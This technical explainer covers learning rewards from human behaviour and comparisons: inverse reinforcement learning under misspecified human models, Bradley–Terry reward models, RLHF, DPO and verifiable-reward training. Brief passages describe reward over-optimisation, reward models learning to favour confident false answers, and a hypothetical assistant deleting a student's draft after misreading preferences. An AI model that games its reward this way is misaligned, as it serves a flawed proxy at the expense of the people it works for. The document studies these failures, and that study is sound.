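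The scale does matter when a machine weighs one person's reward against another's. Suppose two people prefer the same option equally strongly, but one chooses it 80% of the time and the other, who is more erratic, chooses it 60% of the time. If the learner assumes a temperature of 1 for both, it infers a reward difference of 1.386 for the first person and 0.405 for the second, so the second person's wishes count for less than a third as much.

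A mistake about what the demonstrator believes is far more damaging. Suppose a drinks machine has its labels swapped, so that the button marked "tea" gives coffee and the button marked "coffee" gives tea. Visitors prefer tea by ln 4, and each uses the machine only once, so nobody learns from the mistake. They press the button marked "tea" 80% of the time. A learner that knows the wiring, and assumes the visitors do too, treats these presses as choices of coffee and infers a preference for coffee of ln 4. A machine that optimises this reward will serve every visitor coffee.

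Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) give a more familiar case in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. A student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and misses the deadline anyway. The student has underestimated the work, a common error that psychologists call the planning fallacy. A learner that allows only for random noise can't tell this from the opposite case, in which the student overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. A learner that attributes the behaviour to a weakness for short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. Shah and colleagues point out that an assistant with that belief might delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

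### Can the learner infer the behavioural model too?

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that a learner cannot estimate both a person's reward function and a model of how they act from the same behaviour without further assumptions. So if every fixed model of people is wrong, the learner cannot solve the problem just by estimating the model too. The paper describes a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The learner sees only the policy and has to split it into these two parts.

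Several splits fit the person who takes the door:

| Planner | Rewards for door, stairs, staying and B | Why the person takes the door |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: seeks the highest total | 0, −1, 0, 1 | Its total of 9 is the highest |
| Anti-rational: seeks the lowest total | 0, 1, 0, −1 | Its total of −9 is the lowest |
| Indifferent: follows a fixed list of actions | 0, 0, 0, 0 | The door is on the list |
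| Greedy: looks only at the next reward | 1, 0, 0, 1 | It pays 1 at once |

A machine that adopts the second row and tries to help will keep the person in room A forever, because a total of 0 is higher than −8 or −9. Watching the person in other worlds can reduce the ambiguity from potential shaping, but it doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, and all these kinds of pair can still fit.

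The proof that any reward is possible takes one line. It pairs the reward with a planner that returns the observed policy whatever the reward. Results of this kind are common in machine learning, and the usual response is to prefer simple explanations. The paper's more surprising result is that simplicity doesn't rule out a planner that ignores the reward, even though its long list of actions makes it look like a poor explanation.

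The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. The argument has three steps:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward that fit can get the policy by applying one to the other. A program for the pair therefore becomes a program for the policy with a short addition, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
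2. Anyone who has the policy can build the indifferent planner from it in a few lines, and the greedy planner's reward as well. These pairs are therefore only slightly more complex than the policy.
3. It follows that the indifferent and greedy pairs are close to the simplest pairs that fit.

The anti-rational pair needs even less argument. It differs from the rational pair by two minus signs, so the two are about equally complex.

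Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the split most people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable split has to specify how biased a person is in each situation, for instance why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People's judgements of what counts as a bias also vary between cultures, and even with the order of the questions. The policy alone doesn't determine these judgements, so a reasonable split needs a description of them in addition to the policy.

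The weakest part of the argument is the word "slightly". Suppose the shortest way to describe what someone does is to describe their real goals and their real way of planning. The indifferent planner would then contain that same description plus a wrapper. In the usual form of a simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a 20-bit wrapper would make the degenerate pair about a million times less probable. This is consistent with the theorem, which only limits the difference in length. But the length of the wrapper, and whether a pair or its negative is shorter, can depend on the programming language, so description length is a weak basis for deciding whether a person wants something or its opposite.

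Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy. Penalising complexity only in the reward favours the zero reward, and penalising it only in the planner favours the greedy planner. If the planner and the reward must be similarly complex, one can still use the indifferent pair in half the states and the greedy pair in the other half.

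### Assumptions and other kinds of evidence

People judge what others want all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which don't come from observation. One is that someone who repeatedly fails at a task usually didn't want to fail. The result therefore doesn't rule out learning preferences, provided that somebody supplies such assumptions and takes responsibility for them.

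Another possibility is to look inside the decision process. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only four tens would beat her, which is unlikely, but Bob is betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and be judging her chances by the cards, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be judging her chances by his confidence, which suggests that she will lose. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both explanations lead to the same call. Someone who could read Alice's algorithm would see whether it evaluates the cards or Bob's confidence, and whether it calls when she expects to win or to lose. To do this with a human brain, they would first have to establish which activity represents "I will probably win".

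People's reports about themselves are also useful, but reporting is a behaviour too, so a learner needs a model of how people's wishes affect what they say.

Shah and colleagues tested whether modest assumptions are enough in practice. They assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks, and added one of two further assumptions. In one version, they gave the learner the demonstrator's reward in some tasks, so that it could learn the planner there and use it to infer the rewards in the other tasks. In the other, they gave the learner no rewards but assumed that the demonstrator is close to optimal, which rules out the anti-rational planner.

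Their simulated demonstrators moved around a grid with several good and bad locations, where each step could slip sideways. The biases included:

- giving in to a small reward on the way to a large one, or taking a dangerous detour to avoid the temptation;
- underestimating or overestimating the risk of slipping;
- seeing only nearby rewards.

The learner represented the planner with a value iteration network, a neural network whose structure imitates value iteration, so that it could infer a reward from behaviour by gradient descent.

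Learning the planner gave better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network was a much less accurate planner than an exact algorithm, and this loss was much larger than the gain, even when the learner knew some of the rewards, so an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of people did better overall. Shah and colleagues concluded that "at least for the foreseeable future" learners would need some built-in knowledge of human biases. Their results depended as much on the neural planners of 2019 as on human bias, and they expected the method to improve with the planners. The impossibility result doesn't depend on the planner's accuracy, so learners will still need some assumption of this kind.

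### How much damage does a small error do?

Any model of people built into the learner will be approximate, so it matters how the error in the inferred reward grows with the error in the model. Two groups of researchers have analysed this and reached quite different conclusions.

Skalse and Abate's 2023 paper gives exact conditions under which a learner can be wrong about the demonstrator and still learn a suitable reward. If the learned reward only needs to have the same optimal policies as the true one, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality succeeds with any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. This condition is broad, but the visitors at the drinks machine don't meet it. If the learned reward must also rank all other policies correctly, the Boltzmann model can be wrong only in its temperature, the maximum-causal-entropy model can be wrong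 only in its entropy weight, and the optimality model can't be wrong at all.

None of the three is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Suppose we change the rewards in the two rooms so that taking the door gives 900 at once, each later step in B gives −99, and staying in A gives 0. This is roughly the structure of a loan. At a discount factor of 0.9, the later steps have a total weight of 9, so taking the door is worth 900 − 9 × 99 = 9. At 0.91, the weight is 10.1 and the door is worth −101, so a person with that discount factor will refuse it. A learner who assumes the person's discount factor is 0.9 will conclude that the door is worth less than staying in A at 0.9, when under the person's actual reward it is worth more.

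Mistaken beliefs about transition probabilities can also mislead the learner. A ticket that costs 1.5 and pays 1,000 with probability 0.001 loses 0.5 on average. Someone who thinks the probability is 0.002 expects to gain 0.5 and buys it. A learner who assumes the buyer knows the odds has to conclude that the buyer values the prize at 1,500 or more, or enjoys gambling.

The 2023 conditions only distinguish right from wrong, so even a small error counts as a failure. In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate therefore measure the size of the error. They remove all potential shaping and similar changes that leave the ranking of policies intact, rescale both rewards to length 1 and take half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite order. On this scale, a learner with a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities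 has no guarantee of an error below 0.5, however small the mistake. If the observed policy itself can change slightly, a learner that uses any continuous behavioural model, including either of the noisy ones, has no guarantee of an error below the maximum of 1.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, start with a similar warning. When actions are continuous, they can take any set of recordings and construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes, but whose reward is very different from the one the learner infers. This person deviates from the model only in tiny intervals around the recorded actions. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist and go on to prove a more favourable result:

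average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the assumed and the actual policy

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the states that the person visits. The constant c comes from assuming strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards by at least c everywhere. The fit therefore has a single peak that isn't too flat.

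We can check this bound with the visitors at the drinks machine. Their behaviour is 80/20 where the learner expects 20/80, a divergence of 0.83. If the learner considers preferences of up to ln 4 in either direction, c is 0.16 and the bound is 10.4. The actual squared error is (2 × ln 4)² = 7.7. The theorem holds here but is not very reassuring, because the model was badly wrong to begin with. The constant depends strongly on the range of possible rewards. If the preference could be as large as 5, c would fall to 0.0066, and the bound would be about 300 times the divergence.

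Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that a false belief about the transitions can cause. With three actions, rewards between −1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and an error of 0.01 in the transition probabilities, their formula gives a bound of 6. In room A of the original two-room world, no policy diverges from the maximum-causal-entropy policy by more than 1.8, so the bound does not rule out any policy there.

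The two analyses don't contradict each other, because they measure different things:

| | Skalse and Abate | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the reward | Difference in how the rewards rank policies | Squared distance between reward parameters |
| Rewards considered | Every reward function, unless someone restricts the set | A family in which the data single out one reward |
| Guarantee | Must hold for every possible true reward | Holds on average over data sets from one person |

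The measures can disagree in both directions. Doubling a reward changes no decisions but can produce a large squared error. A slight preference for tea and an equally slight preference for coffee are close by squared distance but lead to opposite choices. Skalse and Abate raise this as an objection to Hong and colleagues. Their own measure has the reverse problem. It rescales both rewards to the same length, so it counts mistaking one slight preference for the other as the worst possible error, even though the person would lose almost nothing from the mistake in that one choice.

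The worst case also arises only with particular rewards. In the loan example, a large payment almost cancels a long series of costs, so a small change in discounting reverses the result. With the original rewards in the two rooms, the same error of 0.01 hardly matters. If the observer knows the rewards for the door and for B, assuming a discount factor of 0.91 instead of 0.9 changes the inferred reward for staying in A from 0 to 0.002. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis covers the worst case, and that ruling out some reward functions in advance could remove some of the bad cases, as long as the true one isn't excluded.

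Hong and colleagues' assumptions are also restrictive. They assume that a single reward fits best, but potential shaping prevents this when every reward function is allowed. They also assume log-concavity, and they give a case that violates it. In a grid of nine cells, going up is best when the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so an observer who sees the person go up can't tell whether the reward is low or high.

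Hong and colleagues' experiments fit the favourable theorem. In three small grid worlds, simulated people underestimated either the risk of slipping or the importance of the future, and the learner had to infer the value of the goal. In a spacecraft-landing game, it had to infer the position of the landing pad. The researchers also recorded ten people playing this game and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the learner's model of the players moved from near-perfect piloting towards their actual behaviour, the error in the inferred position shrank without sudden jumps.

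In each of these experiments, the learner had to find one number and knew everything else about the reward. The experiments are therefore good evidence for narrow tasks, such as working out which object a person is steering a robot arm towards. They provide little evidence about learning a person's preferences in general, where the learner has to consider many reward functions and Skalse and Abate's bad cases are harder to exclude.

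### Biased people can be easier to read

A person's biases need not be an obstacle if the learner knows them. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with different biases and measured how much a learner with the correct model of each person could infer about their reward. They used simulations because a real person's true reward is unknown, so the learner's answer could not be checked.

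The experiment used 20 random worlds with ten states and two actions each. The learner had to identify the true reward among 64 candidates from up to 30 observed steps. With enough data, every type of bias except one could, at some setting, make a person's actions reveal more about the reward than a perfectly rational person's actions did. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses modelled on prospect theory. The most informative people were optimists, who overestimated the probability of good outcomes. People who thought an action's possible results were almost equally likely ranked second, and people whose choices were slightly noisy ranked third.

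A driving simulation shows why. The driver had one of four reward functions, which differed in how much speed mattered, and planned three, five or seven steps ahead. The learner was given this planning horizon.

| Steps planned ahead | Typical probability the learner gave to the true reward | Similarity of a second method's estimate to the true reward (1 = same direction) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 |
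| 5 | 44% | 0.940 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.350 |

(The probabilities are geometric averages, calculated from the log losses that Chan and colleagues report.)

With four candidates, the learner would have reached 25% without watching any driving. The far-sighted driver merged into the next lane whatever the reward was, but the short-sighted drivers merged only if the reward put little weight on speed. If it put a lot of weight on speed, they left the road to overtake.

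This advantage disappears if the learner has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues' learner treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial probabilities. In one of their grid worlds, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they can't see the large one further away. The learner assumes they saw both, so it concludes that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one. The harm from the wrong model was much greater than any difference between the biases.

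A roughly correct model recovered much of the loss. In many cases, knowing the type of bias but not its strength was enough to beat the Boltzmann assumption. Assuming a steep discount rate for someone who in fact planned only a fixed number of steps ahead also beat it. These results are averages over random worlds, so one would expect them to fit Hong and colleagues' results better than Skalse and Abate's, and they do.

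### Inferring beliefs together with preferences

Several of these biases are false beliefs about slipping, luck or the time a paper takes. A learner could therefore try to estimate what a person believes as well as what they want, a task that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes.

The drinks machine shows what this requires. Let p be the probability that visitors give to the label being right, and u the amount by which they prefer tea to coffee. If the label is wrong, they expect the other button to give tea. Pressing the button marked "tea" therefore looks better to them by (2p − 1) × u, and the observed 80% implies

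(2p − 1) × u = ln 4

This is one equation with two unknowns:

| Visitors' confidence in the label | Implied preference |
|---|---|
| 100% | Tea, by 1.39 |
| 90% | Tea, by 1.73 |
| 60% | Tea, by 6.93 |
| 40% | Coffee, by 6.93 |
| 0% | Coffee, by 1.39 |

All the rows fit the recordings equally well. The learner who assumed that visitors knew the wiring had, without noticing, chosen the last row.

Evidence about p has to come from somewhere else. Shah and colleagues' method of using tasks with known rewards would work here. Somebody could ask a few visitors to fetch a cup of tea and see which button they press. If nearly all of them press the one marked "tea", they trust the label, and the first row is about right. This assumes that people running an errand believe the same things about the machine as people getting a drink for themselves. Hong and colleagues report that Reddy and colleagues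 (2018) made rewards more accurate by explicitly learning the demonstrator's beliefs about how the world works.

Letting people see the result of their choice is another way to separate the two. A visitor who wanted tea and got coffee will probably press the other button next time, while one who wanted coffee will press the same button again. The second press is more informative than any number of first presses, but only if the visitor notices which drink they got and remembers which button they pressed.

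## Which direction does training on human preferences take?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to make language models more helpful, uses both directions in turn. Developers first infer a reward function from people's judgements, which is an inverse problem. They then freeze this function and train the language model to score well on it, which is a forward problem. According to *Reinforcement Learning in Vision* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), Christiano and colleagues pioneered the method in 2017 with Atari games and robots, and Ouyang and colleagues later scaled it to large language models.

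Writing text fits the model of states and actions well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) treats the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or part of a word) as the action. Each action appends its token to the text, so the transitions are known and involve no chance. Only the reward is missing, because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer or a good summary.

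### Learning a reward from comparisons

Developers usually begin with a language model that they have already fine-tuned on good example responses. This model writes two responses to the same prompt x, and a person picks the better one. To turn such choices into a reward, most developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x,y₁) / [ exp r(x,y₁) + exp r(x,y₂) ] = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) )

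Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This model of the rater's behaviour is the same as Boltzmann rationality in a one-step choice. If 80% of raters prefer the first response, its reward is higher than the second's by ln 4 ≈ 1.386, the same difference as for the 80/20 demonstrator.

The reward model is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to maximise the log-likelihood of the recorded choices:

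Σ ln σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ), summed over all comparisons

where y_w is the response the rater chose and y_l the one they rejected. This inverse problem is much cheaper than the classical one. Because a rater judges finished responses, there is no forward problem to solve for each candidate reward, and fitting the reward is an ordinary classification task.

Comparisons also provide evidence that is missing from demonstrations. In the two-room world, a rater could say whether the stairs are better than staying in A forever, although a perfect demonstrator would choose neither. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that people often find comparing responses easier than writing expert ones. They add that imitation reproduces whatever is common in the data, including common programming mistakes. Comparisons let raters favour good code even if it is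 rare.

### What comparisons leave open

Adding any function of the prompt to the reward changes both responses' scores by the same amount, so the predicted choices stay the same. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the optimal policy does too. This ambiguity is harmless in training, since the language model doesn't choose its prompts. But it means scores for different prompts aren't comparable, so a poem that scores 3 isn't necessarily better than a proof that scores 2.

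Comparisons of whole responses also don't determine how much each token contributed to the reward. A total reward of 1 could come entirely from the last token or be spread over all the tokens. Any two ways of dividing the same total differ only by potential shaping, so they rank responses the same way.

A more serious problem is that there may be no Bradley–Terry reward that fits the raters' preferences. Suppose three raters rank three responses, from best to worst, as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each majority implies a reward difference of ln 2, so the differences A − B, B − C and C − A would add up to 3 ln 2, but for any reward they must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for every comparison. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) warn in *All Roads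 Lead to Likelihood* that pooling the judgements of diverse raters often produces such cycles.

Raters can also be mistaken, like the visitors at the drinks machine. If they fail to notice that a confident answer is false, the reward model will learn to favour confident false answers.

### Optimising the frozen reward

In the forward stage, developers train the language model π to maximise

average of r(x,y) − β × KL( π ‖ π_ref )

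The reference model π_ref is usually the fine-tuned model that generated the responses for the raters. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over responses sampled from π, and β sets the penalty's weight. The penalty works like the entropy bonus in maximum-entropy IRL, except that it favours the reference model's choices instead of uniformly random ones.

Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty is there to keep the responses varied and close to the kind that the raters judged, where the reward model is accurate. Further away, the model's score can rise while the responses get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation.

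The usual algorithm for this stage is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It samples responses from the current model, scores them and makes better-than-expected tokens more likely, while limiting how far each update can change the policy. It needs several large networks at once, including the language model, the reference model, the reward model and often another network that predicts future reward.

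### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses the same comparisons but doesn't need a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning stage. For a single prompt, the forward objective is

Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β ln( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) ], summed over responses y

Now define a candidate policy by reweighting the reference model:

π_r(y) = π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β )

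Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β ln( π_r(y)/π_ref(y) ) + β ln Z

Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y)/π_r(y) )

The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum in the second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_r. The optimal policy is therefore π_r, and the second-to-last equation expresses the reward in terms of its optimal policy.

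Nobody can compute Z in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry likelihood gives the DPO objective:

maximise Σ ln σ( β ln[ π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β ln[ π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

Suppose that β = 0.1 and training moves two responses from 50/50 to 80/20. The implied reward difference is

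0.1 × [ ln(0.8/0.5) − ln(0.2/0.5) ] = 0.1 × [ 0.470 + 0.916 ] = 0.139

This is a tenth of the difference that the same 80/20 split implied for the demonstrator, because the policy now pays only a small price for departing from the reference. A slight preference among raters is therefore enough to change the model's behaviour a lot:

| Raters who prefer the first response | Reward difference | Optimal probability of the first response, starting from 50% |
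|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 53.5% | 0.139 | 80% |
| 60% | 0.405 | 98.3% |
| 80% | 1.386 | 99.9999% |

At β = 0.1, the model almost always gives the response that 60% of the raters prefer, so it doesn't learn to reproduce their disagreement. If every rater preferred the first response, no finite reward would fit best, as with the demonstrator who always takes the first action.

During training, DPO raises the probability of each chosen response and lowers that of each rejected one. The step is nearly full size when the implied reward badly misranks the pair, and shrinks almost to zero when it already ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate. In their tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled sentiment better than PPO, and did as well or better at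 summarising and at replying to single messages.

DPO therefore solves the inverse problem with the policy itself as the unknown, much as inverse soft-Q learning does for demonstrations.

### Why take the detour through a reward?

It is puzzling that developers of the most capable models still train a reward model when DPO can skip it. Swamy and colleagues point out that a reward model can lose information from the comparisons but can't add any, and that sampling new responses can't add any either, since no person judges them.

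They prove that under ideal conditions the detour makes no difference. Take the version without a reference model, with β = 1 and an entropy bonus. Suppose that the permitted reward functions are exactly those that can be written as ln π(y|x) for some permitted policy. The proof has two steps:

1. Fitting a reward and fitting a policy now mean searching the same set of functions with the same likelihood. Both searches therefore find the same function, r(x,y) = ln π(y|x).
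2. The forward stage looks for the policy closest to one proportional to exp r(x,y). But exp r(x,y) is π(y|x), which is already a permitted policy, so the forward stage returns it.

The result holds for any number of comparisons, however poorly they cover the possible responses. Swamy and colleagues prove the same equivalence with a reference model, further assuming that the best possible policies are among the permitted ones. Both theorems assume perfect optimisation.

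They then looked for the difference in practice by training Pythia language models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts, using about 93,000 human comparisons. The reward models started from the same fine-tuned models as the policies, learned from the same comparisons and had only one extra layer. The optimiser was also the same. In the two-stage version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and worst. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, judged the results on 600 test posts.

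The two-stage version's win rate stayed 10 to 12 points above plain DPO's when Swamy and colleagues varied the number of comparisons. A second pass of plain DPO over the data did not close the gap. A round with the reward model also improved a policy that DPO had already trained, without any new human judgements. To rule out the possibility that the method was only exploiting GPT-4o's biases, the researchers measured the policies' performance on the training objective itself and found an improvement there too.

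Swamy and colleagues considered five explanations and found none sufficient:

| Explanation | Evidence that it is not the whole story |
|---|---|
| Samples from the current policy are valuable in themselves | A reward model trained on the original comparisons labels them, so they contain no new human judgements |
| DPO is worse at staying close to the reference model | Both versions used the same penalty; in other researchers' work, adding an explicit penalty to DPO didn't fully close the gap |
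| The second stage makes the search easier | Both versions used the same optimiser, and nearly tripling the number of generated pairs hardly helped |
| Reward models can use more varied data | A round with the reward model still improved on DPO when all the training responses came from one model |
| Reward models are better at judging unfamiliar responses | They were, but they were also better on familiar ones, which still needs explaining |

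The last row comes from a comparison of three kinds of reward model. The first scored the whole response with a single number, the second summed the policy's log-probabilities for each token, and the third was DPO's implied reward. The first was the most accurate on held-out comparisons, and DPO's implied reward was the least accurate. The order was the same when each model was used to pick the best of many new summaries.

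### Is the reward easier to learn than the policy?

Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that for many tasks, judging a response is simpler than producing one. In their example of a maze, learning the reward requires seeing only that routes which reach the exit without crossing a wall are better than all others, whereas learning the policy directly requires data on which way to turn at every junction.

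This is close to Ng and Russell's old argument that a reward describes a task more briefly than a policy does. That argument usually relies on there being fewer possible rewards than policies, but here the two sets are the same size. Swamy and colleagues therefore add the assumption that neural networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions. The first stage then finds a simple reward, and the second considers only policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO has to search among all policies.

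Describing DPO's policy as a reward doesn't make the policy easier to learn. A token's log-probability, like a Q-value, reflects everything that may follow the token, so learning it is as hard as learning the policy. Getting a policy from a reward requires reinforcement learning, whereas a logarithm is enough to get Q-values from a policy.

The explanation predicts that the advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than producing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways:

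- **Two-word summaries.** With so few words to write, there is little left to plan, and the policy should be about as simple as the reward. The round with the reward model improved the win rate by at most about 1 point. GPT-4o supplied the preferences in this test, since no human ones existed.
- **Word overlap.** They replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a metric that measures how much of a human reference summary appears, in order, in the new one. Here the reward is complicated, because computing it requires the text of every reference summary, and anyone who has that text can simply copy it. The reward model brought no improvement, although a second pass of DPO did slightly raise the score.

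They also found that reward models much smaller than the policy could pick the best summary almost as well as ones the same size as the policy, and that much larger ones were no better. This supports the idea that judging summaries is relatively simple.

The evidence is still indirect, because nobody measured how complex the learned rewards and policies were. The ROUGE-L result could also have another explanation. A metric that depends on the wording of one particular summary may be hard for a reward model to learn at all, and a poor reward model would remove the advantage under several of the rival explanations too. The explanation also predicts that the gap between the methods should close with unlimited data, but the gap didn't narrow at any of the data sizes tested. The paper suggests that summarisation needs far more comparisons than were available. It claims only to have found less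 evidence against this explanation than against the others, on one task and one family of models.

### When one of the models is too limited

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) drop the assumption that the permitted rewards and policies include the right ones. They prove that, with unlimited data, the two-stage method does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes strictly better, if only the policy class is too limited. They also prove that DPO does at least as well as the two-stage method if only the reward class is too limited.

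A small example shows both cases. A model can output a correct answer (reward 4), a wrong answer that looks similar (reward −1) or "I don't know" (reward 0). The reference model gives each response a third of the time, and β = 1. A limited network can't distinguish the correct answer from the wrong one, so it has to assign both the same probability if it is a policy, or the same reward if it is a reward model.

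| Limited network | Method | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Either | 97.6% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Policy | Reward model first | 45.0% | 45.0% | 10.0% |
| Policy | DPO | 38.5% | 38.5% | 23.0% |
| Reward model | Reward model first | 38.5% | 38.5% | 23.0% |
| Reward model | DPO | 97.6% | 0.7% | 1.8% |

When the policy is limited, the reward model still scores the correct answer 4 above "I don't know" and the wrong answer only 1 below it. Answering is therefore better than "I don't know" by 1.5 on average, and the forward stage finds the best limited policy for these rewards. DPO instead fits the policy to the comparisons, which record only how often each response wins. A response that is better by 4 wins 98% of the time and one that is better by 2 wins 88%, so DPO gives large advantages too little weight. On the true objective, the two-stage policy scores 1.20 and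 the DPO policy scores 1.13.

A limited reward model discards the difference between a correct answer and a wrong one, and optimisation cannot restore it. This could easily happen in practice. Shi and colleagues point out that Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter language model. Swamy and colleagues found that small reward models judge summaries well, which suggests that the loss may be small on that task, but this may not hold for harder ones.

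If both classes are limited in matching ways, the two methods again give the same result. In that case, running DPO on new preferences between the policy's own responses can do better than either method.

Shi and colleagues also make precise the claim that rewards can be easier to learn. In their task, the true reward depends on only k of d possible features, and both classes contain the right answer. With n comparisons, DPO's error is at least proportional to d/n, while a reward learner that looks for solutions using few features has an error of roughly (k ln d)/n. For 1,000 features of which 5 matter, and 10,000 comparisons, these formulas give 0.1 and 0.003, ignoring constants. If the learner only penalises the total size of the weights, a common substitute for limiting the number of features, the guarantee weakens to the square root of the second formula, or about 0.06. The advantage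 therefore depends on how the learner searches for a simple reward as well as on whether one exists.

Some researchers want a separate reward for reasons other than performance. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that DPO stores people's preferences in the weights of one particular policy, where nobody can inspect, correct or reuse them. They think RLHF still ties the reward too closely to the policy. They propose learning a standalone reward from expert data, then having people and automated testers search it for faults and repair them. Their paper reports no experiments. A separate reward network isn't necessarily readable, and Malomgré and Simoens acknowledge that the deep models that generalise best are also the hardest to edit.

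### Answers that a program can check

For some tasks, developers can check a response directly instead of inferring a reward, by running a program against tests or comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as Wu and colleagues describe it, gives a response a reward of 1 if it passes such a check and 0 if it fails. The developers write the reward function by hand, so this is purely a forward problem.

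DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons through problems, was trained with this approach using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the algorithm samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two out of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433. Each correct answer then gets a score of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and training makes the correct ones more probable. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, the scores are zero and the group's rewards don't change the model. Because GRPO compares answers within a group, it doesn't need the extra network that PPO uses to predict future reward.

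Swamy and colleagues' puzzle about information doesn't arise here, because running a new program against tests produces a new fact about that program. Further sampling can therefore provide information that wasn't in the original data, whereas a learned reward model only extrapolates from old judgements when it scores a new response.

This method avoids the problems of potential shaping, biased raters and intransitive preferences, but it relies on the check capturing what people want. For example, a program can pass every test and still be unreadable. Sun and van der Schaar note that most tasks have no rule-based reward. They count even mathematical reasoning as a task with a missing reward, because somebody still has to produce the data that the rule checks against.

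### Reading a reward back out of a model

The forward stage turns a reward into a policy, so an outsider might try to recover the reward from the trained policy. The DPO formula suggests doing this by comparing the model's probabilities before and after training.

In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to models trained only on demonstrations. They prove that ordinary supervised fine-tuning is a special case of inverse Q-learning, so a fine-tuned model implies a reward for every token. They extract this reward relative to a baseline and use it for further reinforcement learning. The resulting models did better than the fine-tuned ones in tests of following instructions. Setting the reward to ln π and optimising it with the usual entropy bonus would return the fine-tuned model, so the improvement must come from something the second stage changes, such as the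 baseline.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (*IR³*, 2026) try to recover the reward used in RLHF, assuming access to samples from the models before and after training but not to the original reward model. For each prompt, they mix one response from the trained model with four from the model before training, and train a new network to identify the trained model's response. The probability that a given response in the mix came from the trained model is proportional to π(y)/π_ref(y), which equals exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Since Z is the same for all five responses, it cancels, and the network's best possible scores are r/β plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

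In the earlier example, where training moved two responses from 50/50 to 80/20, this method would give a difference of 1.386 instead of 0.139. An investigator who doesn't know β can recover the order and relative size of the rewards for a prompt, but not their scale.

Beigi and colleagues tested the method by training Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on each of five known reward models and then trying to recover them. In their introduction, they claim a correlation of at least 0.89 between the recovered and true rewards for all five, but their reported correlations range from 0.81 to 0.89. The two rewards agreed on 84% to 88% of comparisons between two responses.

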